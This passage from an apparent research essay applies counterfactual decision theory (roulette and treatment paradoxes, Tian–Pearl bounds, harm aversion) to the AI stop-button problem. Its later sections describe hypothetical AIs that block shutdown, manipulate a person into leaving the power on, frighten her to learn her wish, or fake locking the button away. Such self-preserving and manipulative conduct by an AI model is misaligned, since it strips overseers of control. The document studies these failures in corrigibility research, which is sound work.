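Under this rule, the player should therefore keep the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil call this nonsensical and attribute it to the rule's dependence on unrealised outcomes, which they say violates classical decision theory. They add that an incoherent rule should be open to a money pump or some other scenario with absurd results, and offer the roulette game as one such scenario.

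The result depends on the assumption of independence. Let k be the probability that switching kills the player. Because the seven-chamber gun is safer by 1/42, it saves him with probability k + 1/42, and the expected score for switching is

0.5 × (k + 1/42) − k = 1/84 − k/2.

The rule favours the deadlier gun only when k exceeds 1/42. If the spins are independent, k is 5/42. If everyone who would survive the usual gun would also survive the other, k is zero and the rule recommends switching. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that Gelman and Mikhaeil assume independence whether the spins are truly random or only unknown to the player.

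Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedy is to calculate each gun's survival chance before applying the asymmetric rule. Switching then scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which is positive. They justify this by treating the spin as random in itself rather than as a hidden fact about the player. They contrast the game with a snakebite that has two possible antidotes. One fails in the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh who have a different condition. The survival rates are the same as in the roulette game, but each antidote would save or fail particular people, and Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that a do-no-harm rule may then favour the antidote with the lower survival rate.

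The philosopher Alan Hájek would also doubt that there is a hidden fact about the spin. In the abstract of *Contra Counterfactism*, he asks whether there is an exact number of heads that would come up if he tossed a coin 1,000 times. He is arguing against the view that for every supposition, there is one particular world that would be actual if the supposition were true. He attributes this view to Bradley and Stefánsson, among others. The simple version of their theory implies it, but they mention a more general version that doesn't. The button is usually more like the snakebite than the spin, because the wire is either sound or broken before anyone presses the button. But if a loose contact worked purely at random, there might be no fact about whether pressing the button would have stopped the AI.

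### A circle of treatments

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise an objection that doesn't rely on independence. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and rank six results from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, death: 1/6 | 4, latent tuberculosis: 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, resistance to strong antibiotics: 1/2 | 5, cure with side effects: 1/2 |
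| Weak antibiotics | 3, resistance to weak antibiotics: 5/6 | 6, cure without side effects: 1/6 |

Their rule switches treatments if the new one is at least as likely to benefit a patient as to harm her, judged by her two potential outcomes. Depending on how the outcomes are correlated, strong antibiotics give a better result than no treatment with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, and weak antibiotics beat strong ones with a probability in the same range. No treatment beats weak antibiotics with a probability between 2/3 and 5/6. If the outcomes are independent, the three probabilities are 7/12, 7/12 and 25/36, so the rule leads from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics and back to no treatment. A patient who paid a small fee for each switch would end up where she started with less money.

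This is a stronger objection than the roulette game because no assumption about correlation removes the circle. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead. If the numbers from 1 to 6 are the utilities, all three treatments average 3.5, so there is no circle. But a preference for avoiding harm doesn't have to be a pairwise rule. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), which Stensrud co-wrote, had already described a patient who holds a counterfactual notion of harm and maximises the expected value of a utility function that includes it.

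### The theorem on potential outcomes

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that both objections use the wrong domain to assess coherence. They define an outcome as the decision D, all the potential outcomes Y(0), …, Y(K − 1), and the patient's observed characteristics X. The decision-maker ranks every probability distribution over such outcomes, including those that would arise only if a doctor knew each patient's potential outcomes in advance, which no real doctor does.

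Their representation theorem states that this ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity exactly when some utility function

ũ(D; Y(0), …, Y(K − 1), X)

represents it by its expected value. As Koch and colleagues acknowledge, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applied to a larger set of outcomes, so it needs no new proof.

A fifth axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes, requires indifference between two distributions if both assign probability one to the same decision and the same characteristics, and both give the actual outcome the same probabilities. What would have happened under other decisions makes no difference. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when an ordinary utility u(D; Y(D), X) represents them. The standard theory is therefore a special case of the larger one, and the fifth axiom corresponds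 to ethical actualism.

On the larger domain, the treatments no longer form a circle, because "strong antibiotics when the alternative is nothing" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative is weak ones" are different options. With independent outcomes, the six options have a consistent order:

1. No treatment instead of weak antibiotics (25/36).
2. Strong antibiotics instead of nothing, and weak instead of strong (7/12 each).
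3. No treatment instead of strong antibiotics, and strong instead of weak (5/12 each).
4. Weak antibiotics instead of nothing (11/36).

This resolves the contradiction, but a patient who accepts one offer at a time would still go round the circle and pay the fees.

Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to how preferences on the larger domain translate into choices between ordinary lotteries. Under a menu-dependent projection, the decision-maker compares each lottery only with the others on offer. This can produce circular preferences and violate Sen's condition that an option chosen from a large menu should still be acceptable when some of the rejected options are removed. Under a context-dependent projection, she compares each lottery with a fixed set of lotteries, whether or not they are on offer. Each lottery then has a single score, so her preferences can't be circular.

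If we score each option by the expected number of the other two it would beat, giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 0.89. With this score, however, the ranking of two lotteries can depend on a third that nobody can choose. Koch and colleagues also show that such choices can violate independence when we look only at realised outcomes.

They defend the roulette result with a courtroom example. A judge can release an arrested person or set cash bail, which may lead to detention. Of those released, 5/6 would not be rearrested before trial, compared with 6/7 of those given bail. If the outcomes under the two choices are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 6/42 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge who puts more weight on harm caused by the state may reasonably choose release, even though the probabilities are the same as for the two guns. An ordinary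 utility function can also favor the deadlier gun if it penalizes switching heavily enough. The roulette result is absurd because the do-no-harm rule doesn't suit the game, so it doesn't show that the rule is incoherent.

Koch and colleagues also criticise the remedy of averaging survival chances first. For outcomes of 0 and 1, the asymmetric rule can also be written as 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁), where y₀ and y₁ are survival with the usual gun and with the safer one. Putting the survival chances into this version gives −1/21 again instead of 1/84. Two ways of writing the same payoffs therefore lead to opposite choices, and the table of payoffs doesn't determine which to use.

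### Regret and the Allais paradox

The best-known evidence that people violate the ordinary axioms comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies u(3000) > 0.8 u(4000), and the second implies the opposite.

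Koch and colleagues reproduce both choices with a utility for regret from earlier work by David Bell. It adds to the money won, y, a term that depends on the difference r between this and what the other option would have paid:

y + 1 − exp(−λr).

Losing by a given amount hurts more than winning by the same amount pleases. The values below are for λ = 0.003 and independent lotteries.

| Choice | $4,000 gamble | $3,000 option |
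|---|---|---|
| 80% chance against certainty | 1,580 | 2,985 |
| 20% chance against 25% chance | −820 | −23,664 |

This differs from Bradley and Stefánsson's explanation of the paradox. They suggest that regret matters much less in the second choice, because someone who wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. In this calculation, the expected regret from choosing the $4,000 gamble is the same in both choices, since each has a 20% chance of winning nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000. The second preference arises because the regret at missing $4,000 is about 20 times the regret at missing $3,000. So the example shows that a counterfactual utility function can produce these choices, but it is weak evidence that people have this particular one.

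The representation theorem does not determine which utility to use. Koch and colleagues think decision-makers should choose the utility and statisticians should find the best decision for it. A coherent utility can still be unwise. The score of 1.11 counts wins and ignores how bad the losses are, so it ranks leaving patients untreated first, although a sixth of untreated patients die within a year.

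### Control as an ordinary utility

For control, let the outcome be the pair (O(H = stop), O(H = run)). This pair has four possible values, and a utility function assigns a number to each. The indicator that the two entries differ is then an ordinary utility function on this domain, as is the utility function that rewards only control.

| Policy, with a sound wire | Pair | "The two differ" | Control |
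|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | (stop, run) | 1 | 1 |
| Defy | (run, stop) | 1 | 0 |
| Always halt | (stop, stop) | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | (run, run) | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, both responsive policies rank above both constant ones. No utility function over wishes and responses can produce this ranking. If the wire is intact with probability 0.95, complying scores 0.95 in either column, however unlikely the person is to want the AI stopped.

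The theorem of Koch and colleagues covers cases where the decision-maker's own choice determines which potential outcome becomes actual. With a button, another person's wish determines this, so it takes some argument to show which of their results still apply.

The representation theorem applies no matter who makes the choice, because it requires only a set of outcomes and a ranking of all lotteries over them. If we replace the decision with the wish, each outcome becomes a triple of the wish and the two potential outcomes. There are eight such triples, and the four axioms again yield a utility function over them.

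The reduction to ordinary utility carries over. With the wish in place of the decision, the fifth axiom requires indifference between two situations if the person is certain to have the same wish in both and the actual outcome has the same distribution. The two offices from the beginning are such a pair, so anyone who prefers the office with the working button rejects the fifth axiom but can still accept the other four. An optimal policy for the control utility exists under the same conditions as for the stop-button utility.

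An AI's preferences between policies can't form a circle as the treatments did. That circle arose because each treatment was both an option and part of the standard for judging other options. An AI that compares policies judges them all by the same two wishes, so each policy has one distribution over pairs and one expected score, and the policies can be ranked by score.

Potential outcomes play a different role for an AI than for a doctor. A doctor's choice selects one of the potential outcomes without changing any of them. If part of her utility depends only on the potential outcomes, it adds the same amount to every treatment and can't affect her choice for a given group of patients. Control belongs entirely to this part of utility. That part can guide an AI because the AI's policy and its repairs change the potential outcomes.

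The reasons for such preferences also differ. Regret and the duty to do no harm concern what the decision-maker could have done. The kidney case is a closer parallel, because its fairness depends on how a coin might have landed, which nobody chooses. Bradley and Stefánsson let any event be a supposition, so their lists can include the world that would result if the person had the other wish.

The control utility can also lead to strange choices. Suppose one button works properly on 90% of days and does the reverse of what the person wants on the other 10%. A second button works properly on 84% of days, leaves the AI running whatever she wants on 8%, and leaves it stopped whatever she wants on 8%. Whether she wants the AI running or stopped, she gets her wish 90% of the time with the first button and 92% with the second. But she has control on 90% of days with the first and only 84% with the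 second, so an AI that values only control installs the first, even though it gives her what she wants less often. As with the two guns, the preference is coherent. But a person who cares mostly about getting her way would do better to give some weight to matching as well.

### Giving up completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley keeps ordinary outcomes and drops the completeness axiom instead. His 2024 work on shutdown considers an AI that can leave its stop button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the assumptions of his argument, including transitive preferences, planning by working backwards from later choices, and indifference to whether the AI has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, an AI that has a preference between the results with and without a press tries to cause or prevent the press to get the result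 it prefers.

As with a fixed payoff for shutting down, only exact indifference keeps an AI with complete preferences from interfering. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after either improves. On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers A to B if it would reliably choose A, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

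In 2025 he proposed training AIs to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. His main theorem is that, given some further conditions, such an AI maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment.

Suppose an AI's work is worth 2 if someone presses its shutdown button at noon and 10 if it runs until evening. Blocking the button lowers the chance of a noon shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 but reduces the value of the work by 1 in either case. An ordinary maximiser blocks the button, because the expected value of doing so is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, compared with 6 for leaving it alone. Thornley's agent instead gives the two running times fixed weights that don't depend on what it does. If each weight is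 ½, blocking is worth 5 and leaving the button alone is worth 6, so the agent leaves it alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a game in which the AI can block its shutdown, cause it or defer to a person.

A standard objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose the agent has a long history A and lacks a preference between A and a short history B. It may swap A for B, and then B for A−, a slightly worse version of A, leaving it worse off than when it started. Critics worry that a capable AI would notice this and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, refusing A− because it gave up A earlier. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect present choices in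 this way. Thornley cares only whether developers can train an AI to choose this way. If they can, money pumps give it no reason to change its preferences.

Even if this reply succeeds, the agent doesn't value the person's control. If her wire is broken and repairing it lowers utility by 1 whatever the length of the day, the agent leaves it broken, because the repair's only other effect is to make an early shutdown more likely, which the agent ignores. It leaves a working button alone for the same reason. An AI whose utility includes the pair of potential outcomes would repair the wire if it valued her control at more than 1.

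## Can counterfactual utilities be estimated from evidence?

An AI that values a person's control has to judge how likely she is to have it, both with the wire as it is and after a repair. On any one day, the AI can observe only one entry of the pair (O(H = stop), O(H = run)), the one for the wish she has. Doctors have the same problem, because when a patient takes a drug, they can't observe what would have happened without it. Statisticians have worked out which questions they can still answer from the data.

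### What each kind of evidence can establish

A log of ordinary days records how often each wish occurs together with each outcome. As in the hidden timer example, these frequencies may not even be enough to work out how often the AI would stop if we set the person's wish to "stop".

An experiment can. Suppose a coin toss each morning tells her which wish to pursue, and she then tries in earnest to get it. The toss has nothing to do with the condition of the wire, so over many days the results reveal two success rates:

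a = P(O = stop | do(H = stop)) and b = P(O = run | do(H = run)).

This assumes that she pursues an assigned wish just as she would pursue her own.

A full causal model provides more information than an experiment because it lets us compute both counterfactual outcomes for the same background conditions. We can then find c, the probability that both equations for control hold on the same day.

A designer can therefore score control by adding up one term per wish, as the stop-button utility does, which requires only a and b. She can also reward control itself, but that requires c, which a and b usually don't determine.

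### From two success rates to a range

Let c, s, r and d be the shares of days with each of the four patterns: the outcome follows the wish, the AI always stops, it always runs, or it does the reverse of the wish. A stop wish succeeds on the first two kinds of day, so a = c + s. A run wish succeeds when the outcome follows the wish or the AI always runs, so b = c + r. The four shares add up to 1, which gives a + b = 1 + c − d, or

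c = a + b − 1 + d.

The experiment supplies a and b but not d. Since d can't be negative, and c can't exceed either success rate,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b).

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) derived these bounds for causes and effects in general. They call c the "probability of necessity and sufficiency", the chance that an outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. They treat the unknown shares as variables and the measured frequencies as constraints, then use linear programming to find the largest and smallest possible c. The bounds are sharp, meaning that they can't be narrowed without more data or further assumptions.

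If each wish succeeds 90% of the time, c is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and at most 0.9. Three different buttons would produce these success rates.

| Button | Follows the wish | Always stops | Always runs | Reverses the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes sticks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Fails independently under each wish | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sometimes reverses | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

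With about 900 trials of each wish, we could estimate each success rate to within two percentage points, but we couldn't tell which of these buttons is on the desk even after a million trials. The probability that her wish makes any difference, c + d, is even less certain, since it could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.

The uncertainty about c shrinks as the button becomes more reliable. With success rates of 50%, c could be anything from 0 to 0.5. When the rates rise to 99%, c lies between 0.98 and 0.99, a range narrow enough that few designers would mind it.

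### Narrowing the range

The log becomes useful when we combine it with the experiment. On a day when the outcome would be the opposite of whatever she wished, she doesn't get what she wants. So d can't exceed the share of ordinary days on which outcome and wish disagree. Suppose they disagree on only 3% of ordinary days, perhaps because the AI tends to get stuck running during long jobs that she wants it to finish anyway. Then c is at most 0.83.

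| Evidence | What we know about c |
|---|---|
| Log alone, with agreement on 97% of days | Between 0 and 0.97 |
| Experiment alone, with success rates of 90% | Between 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Both | Between 0.8 and 0.83 |
| Experiment, if reversal is impossible | 0.8 |
| Full causal model | An exact value |

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how much can be learned by combining experimental and observational data. A man took a drug and died, and the manufacturer points to an experiment in which 16 of 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. A standard calculation from these figures would imply that the drug caused one in eight of the deaths among people who took it. But among people who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment shows that 1.4% of people would die without the drug, or 28 of these 2,000.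 The 28 non-users who died account for all of them, so the two users who died would have lived without the drug. Apart from sampling error, the drug certainly killed the man. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to get this result, and real data will rarely be so decisive.

The fourth row of the table assumes monotonicity. In the lawsuit, this would mean that the drug never prevents a death, and for the button, that no fault makes the AI do the opposite of what the person wants. Then d = 0, and c = a + b − 1 exactly. Partial knowledge of the mechanism can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the Tian–Pearl bounds by excluding joint distributions that conflict with the known causal structure.

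Buttons are also easier to test than patients. A technician can ask the AI to stop, restart it, and a minute later check that it runs when she wants it to. If nothing relevant has changed, the two trials show both entries of the pair under the same background conditions. Tian and Pearl think it is reasonable to assume constant background conditions for physical devices, but less so for economies, where outside shocks are frequent. The wire meets this condition, but the AI may not, because the first trial could change how it behaves in the second.

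### Which utilities can experiments settle?

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, determine exactly which counterfactual utilities can be estimated from data. They work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. In their setting, a doctor makes a decision d for a patient with potential outcomes y₀, …, y_{K−1}, one for each possible decision. The data come from earlier decisions in which every option had some chance of being chosen and, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice did not depend on the potential outcomes. A randomised trial meets both conditions.

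They call a counterfactual utility additive if it has the form

ũ(d; y₀, …, y_{K−1}) = g(y₀, …, y_{K−1}) + Σ_k w_k(d, y_k).

In an additive utility, each term w_k can depend on the decision and only one potential outcome. The term g can combine the potential outcomes in any way but can't depend on the decision. Koch and Imai prove that the data determine the difference in expected utility between any two policies if and only if the utility is additive. Otherwise, two populations can produce the same data but differ in how much better one policy is than another.

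Regret is an example of how g works. A doctor's regret is the best outcome the patient could have had minus the outcome the patient got. No trial can measure the average best outcome, because it depends on the joint distribution of outcomes under the different treatments. But it is the same whichever treatment the doctor chooses, so it cancels when the doctor compares the treatments' average regret.

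The term g doesn't cancel for an AI, because the AI's policy and repairs change the potential outcomes themselves. The relevant result is therefore Koch and Imai's stricter one, that data determine the expected utility itself only if the utility is a sum of the w_k terms, with no separate g.

We can derive the condition for the button directly. Take a small share ε of days from "always stops" and the same share from "always runs", and give ε each to "follows" and "reverses". Both success rates stay the same, so no experiment could detect the change. Expected utility changes by

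ε × [u(follows) + u(reverses) − u(always stops) − u(always runs)].

An experiment can determine expected utility only if the expression in brackets is zero. The same equation appeared in the responsiveness proof, where it limited what a utility over histories can express. Utilities that reward only control, or responsiveness itself, do not satisfy the equation either.

Koch and colleagues (2026) describe the same restriction as a condition on preferences. Their axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual correlation, requires a decision-maker to be indifferent between two situations with the same decision and patient characteristics if each potential outcome, taken separately, has the same distribution in both. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when an additive utility without a separate g represents them. Someone with such preferences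 is indifferent between the button that sometimes sticks and the one that sometimes reverses. That seems reasonable if she only wants to get her way, but less so if she might need to stop the AI in an emergency and would find a reversed command more dangerous than a stuck one. She could express part of that concern by giving more weight to stop wishes.

When a doctor has only two options, every additive utility ranks her policies exactly as some ordinary utility does, so counterfactuals add nothing to her choice. With three or more options, the rankings can differ. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrested person, release him under supervision, or detain him until trial. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. No ordinary utility can express this regret, but it can be estimated from data because it depends on only one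 potential outcome. The judge may also want to avoid releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. This preference depends on two potential outcomes at once, so it can't be estimated from data.

The asymmetric do-no-harm rule from the roulette example is not additive. Koch and Imai also provide an algorithm that needs no data and checks whether a proposed utility is additive by testing if a set of linear equations has a solution.

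### What the stop-button utility gives up

The stop-button utility, U = B(H = stop) + V(H = run), passes the test because each term involves a single wish. Designers can estimate B from trials with a stop wish and V from trials with a run wish. This works even if B and V score a whole day in detail, because designers never need both values from the same trial.

Suppose each term simply records whether she gets her wish, and both have weight ½. The expected score is then

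(a + b)/2 = (1 + c − d)/2.

So the AI in effect maximises the probability of control minus the probability of reversal. It gains as much from turning a reversed button into a stuck one as from turning a stuck button into a working one. The utility function can't reward responsiveness as such, because that would mean adding the probability of reversal, d, rather than subtracting it.

The loss is small if reversals are rare. If they are impossible, the score rises and falls with c alone, so the AI ranks policies as it would if it valued only control. Koch and Imai prove more generally that when outcomes have two values and monotonicity holds, every counterfactual loss is additive. A designer who cares about control itself can therefore use the simple sum and have her engineers look for faults that reverse a command.

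### The case for measuring harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson argue in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022) that agents need the joint quantities anyway. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who recover but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
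| Patients who die but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

The two treatments look the same in a trial that only counts recoveries, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The treatments resemble the sticking and reversing buttons, which have the same success rates but fail in different ways.

To define harm, they compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Suppose the agent takes action a, the result is y, and U is the patient's utility. If ā is the default action and Y_ā the result it would have produced, the harm is

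h(a, y) = Σ_{y*} P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

This is the average amount by which the patient would have been better off under the default, counting cases where she would have been worse off as zero. Benefit is defined the same way, but with the two utilities swapped. The expected gain in utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues instead propose maximising U − λh, where a positive λ makes the agent averse to harm.

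Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the $10 trade, however large the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. It treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

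Their main theorem concerns "factual" objectives, which depend only on the action, its context and the actual result. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any factual objective, the way results depend on actions can change so that maximising the objective leads to a strictly harmful choice, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions. The theorem assumes that the patient's preferences depend enough on the result that the choice of action doesn't settle everything in advance. An agent that maximises U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is positive, never makes a strictly harmful choice.

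For example, a designer could penalise deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, and the agent would then choose treatment 1. Now suppose a change in the disease swaps the two mechanisms, so that treatment 1 kills and treatment 2 is harmless. The recovery rates are still 80%, so the agent still chooses treatment 1.

The theorem shows that such changes exist but not that they are likely. It also assumes that the harm-averse agent knows the correct causal model after the change, while the other agent sees only results. A harm-averse agent that saw only recovery rates couldn't tell that the mechanisms had swapped either. The theorem is a good argument for including causes in the objective, but the agent still has to find out what the causes are. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown.

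They also test the approach on aripiprazole, a drug for which a statistical model, fitted to data from randomised trials, predicts how much each dose reduces the severity of symptoms. Harm is measured against taking no drug. The best dose falls from 19.3 mg a day with no aversion to harm to 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the dose with the greatest effect, a little less effect buys much less harm:

- giving up 0.2% of the effect halves the expected harm,
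- giving up 2% reduces it by 90%.

These figures depend on the model using the same random terms for a patient at every dose, an assumption that can't be tested with the trial data. It determines how her results at different doses are related, so a different assumption could give a different amount of harm from the same data.

### Objections from medical statistics

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach to treatment "dangerously misguided". They mainly criticize Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl's proposal to judge treatments by the probabilities that they benefit or harm a patient.

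In one of Dawid and Senn's examples, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Dawid and Senn would treat everyone, since no other rule produces more recoveries. By the Tian–Pearl bounds, the treatment saves between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between 0% and 21%. An agent with λ = 2 counts each harm three times as heavily as each benefit. If nobody is harmed, it scores treatment at 0.28 and treats. If 21% are harmed, it scores treatment at 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.14 and withholds it. Both cases fit the trial data, so the data don't determine whether the agent should treat.

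Dawid and Senn object on ethical grounds that fewer patients recover whenever the counterfactual approach leads to a different decision. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, makes the same point about deaths and adds that the choice of utility function remains highly subjective. The arithmetic is right, but the objection treats a death caused by the doctor and a death caused by the disease as equally bad, which defenders of harm aversion dispute. Koch and colleagues give the same kind of reply with their bail example. The objection does show how much benefit is lost through harm aversion. Nothing is lost in the example with two treatments, and 2% of the effect is lost for aripiprazole, but refusing the treatment in Dawid and Senn's example would mean 28 fewer recoveries per 100 patients.

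In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) deny Mueller and Pearl's charge that they wanted to purge counterfactual reasoning from medicine. They claim to prove that counterfactual analyses of harm and analyses based only on experiments always agree on whether a treatment is harmful, so that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals would make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The remaining dispute is over cases like treatment 2, where counting recoveries doesn't show how the patients died.

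Dawid and Senn also share Hájek's doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. They allow an exception for deterministic systems that people fully understand, where both potential outcomes are known in advance. A stop button's circuit comes close to being such a system, because an engineer can trace the wire and work out what each signal would do. The person's decisions and the AI's learned policy do not come close, so part of the control relation would still have to be estimated from trials even if the wiring diagram were perfect.

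## What fails when people react to the agent?

An AI with the stop-button utility plans as if a hidden coin flip had determined the person's wish before the day began. But people often want an AI stopped because of something it has just done. A commenter on *Stop button* pointed out that earlier work by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor was quite similar. Her approach, causal-counterfactual utility indifference, sets the button, rather than the wish, from outside. Two problems with it show what can go wrong when an AI plans with such an assumption.

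### Setting the button from outside

Imagine an invisible mechanism attached to the button. With a tiny probability ε it holds the button up whatever anyone does, and with the same probability it pushes the button down. Otherwise it does nothing. The AI can see the button but not the mechanism. Let U_a be its goal if the button stays up and U_b its goal if the button goes down, such as shutting down properly. The AI gets q·U_a when the mechanism holds the button up, (1 − q)·U_b when the mechanism pushes it down, and nothing in all other cases. Its expected utility is

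ε·(q·E[U_a | do(button up)] + (1 − q)·E[U_b | do(button down)]).

The AI has no reason to press the button or block it, because it cares only about cases where pushing on the button has no effect. It gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it sees whether the button ends up pressed, then pursues the matching goal.

The mechanism almost always does nothing, so the AI ignores nearly everything that could actually happen and therefore accepts bad bets. Suppose the button ends up where the person wants it 99% of the time. With q = ½, the AI plans as if her intention and the button were unrelated, so it expects them to match only half the time. Someone offers to pay the AI $3 if they differ, and the AI must pay $2 if they match. If money helps both goals equally, the AI values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = $0.50. It actually loses 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = $1.95 on average.

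The AI also has a motive to manipulate people. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the person tries to press the button, and that she cuts the power if it won't go down, reducing U_a from 10 to 0. Under do(button up), U_a then averages 7. If the AI first persuades her never to touch the power supply, the average rises to 10, a gain of 3, or 1.5 after weighting by ½. So the AI manipulates her to prepare for a jammed button, although the mechanism jams the button only with probability ε. The designer could ask her to leave the power on if the button ever jams, but relying on that would be unwise.

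Both problems arise because an AI that disregards most of the actual probability ends up with odd beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions and behaviour. A method that didn't use a causal counterfactual might avoid these problems, but it isn't clear that such a method exists.

The stop-button utility avoids most of the second problem because it sets the wish and lets the button work normally, so the AI doesn't need to prepare for a jammed button. The AI still makes bad bets, because it treats the human's wish as unrelated to its own behavior. In one of tailcalled's examples, someone bets the AI $100,000 that it could do something very unsafe without being shut down. The AI would even stake everything it owns against a single dollar, because money is useful only for V, and V counts only under do(H = run), where nobody ever wants the AI stopped.

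### Acting alarmingly to learn the wish

Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, challenged the design in a long exchange below *Stop button*. He began by pointing out that the AI has to treat the person's wish as evidence of whether B or V counts, or it would ignore her when she asked it to stop. He then asked why the AI wouldn't frighten her into wanting it stopped if V is going badly and B offers an easy point. He also asked why, if its plans for V alarm her, the AI wouldn't dismiss her wish as an ordinary reaction, with no intervention behind it, and lock the door to the button.

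Tailcalled answered that frightening her can't change the coin. The AI also doesn't learn to dismiss wishes that seem to have ordinary causes, because some interventions in training happen while it is doing alarming things, and it has to stop then too.

Soares objected that the AI would still frighten her to find out how the coin landed. Whether he is right depends on what the intervention does. Suppose the AI can start a long job that nobody can interrupt. If she wants it to run, V is 1 with the job and 0.8 without it. Otherwise she wants it to stop by evening, and B is 0 if it has started the job and 1 if it hasn't. With even odds, waiting all day scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. The AI could also make an alarming noise first, which lowers V by 0.05.

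| How the intervention works | Score for waiting | Score for making the noise first |
|---|---|---|
| It corrects her only when she departs from the coin | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| It sets her wish at every moment | 0.9 | 0.875 |

In the first row, when she hears the noise, she goes straight to the button if the coin shows "stop" but stays strangely calm if it shows "run". The AI immediately learns which side came up and can safely start the job if it was "run". In the second row, the noise can't change when she goes to the button, so the AI loses utility on the noise and learns nothing.

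Soares is right about the first kind of intervention and tailcalled about the second. The objection shows that the designer has to specify the whole course of the wish, including its timing, which the original post didn't do clearly. Tailcalled admitted this and suggested that the wish could change partway through. Soares then considered an AI that believes that one coin sets her wish for now and that a second coin, tossed at an unknown time, will replace that wish and decide whether B or V counts. If the chance that the second toss is still to come halves every year, a request on the third day to stop raises the probability that B counts from 50% to only 50.3%, so the AI would resist being stopped, though it would readily comply twenty years later.

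After several revisions, Soares arrived at a version he couldn't immediately find a flaw in. The AI believes that her desire to stop it follows a course it can't influence. B counts if that desire ever exceeds a threshold, and otherwise V counts. Tailcalled noticed that the AI must also assign a separate, substantial probability to her never wanting to stop it. If it instead believed she had an independent 1% chance of wanting this each day, the chance that she would never want it in 1,000 days would be about 1 in 23,000. The AI would conclude that B almost certainly counts and press its own button on the first morning.

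Even then, the AI might try to hurry her. It can't change whether she wants it to stop, but it can influence how soon she shows it, for example by pretending that it is about to lock the button away. Tailcalled conceded that some tricks like this may remain, but argued that open threats could backfire because frightened people hide what they want.

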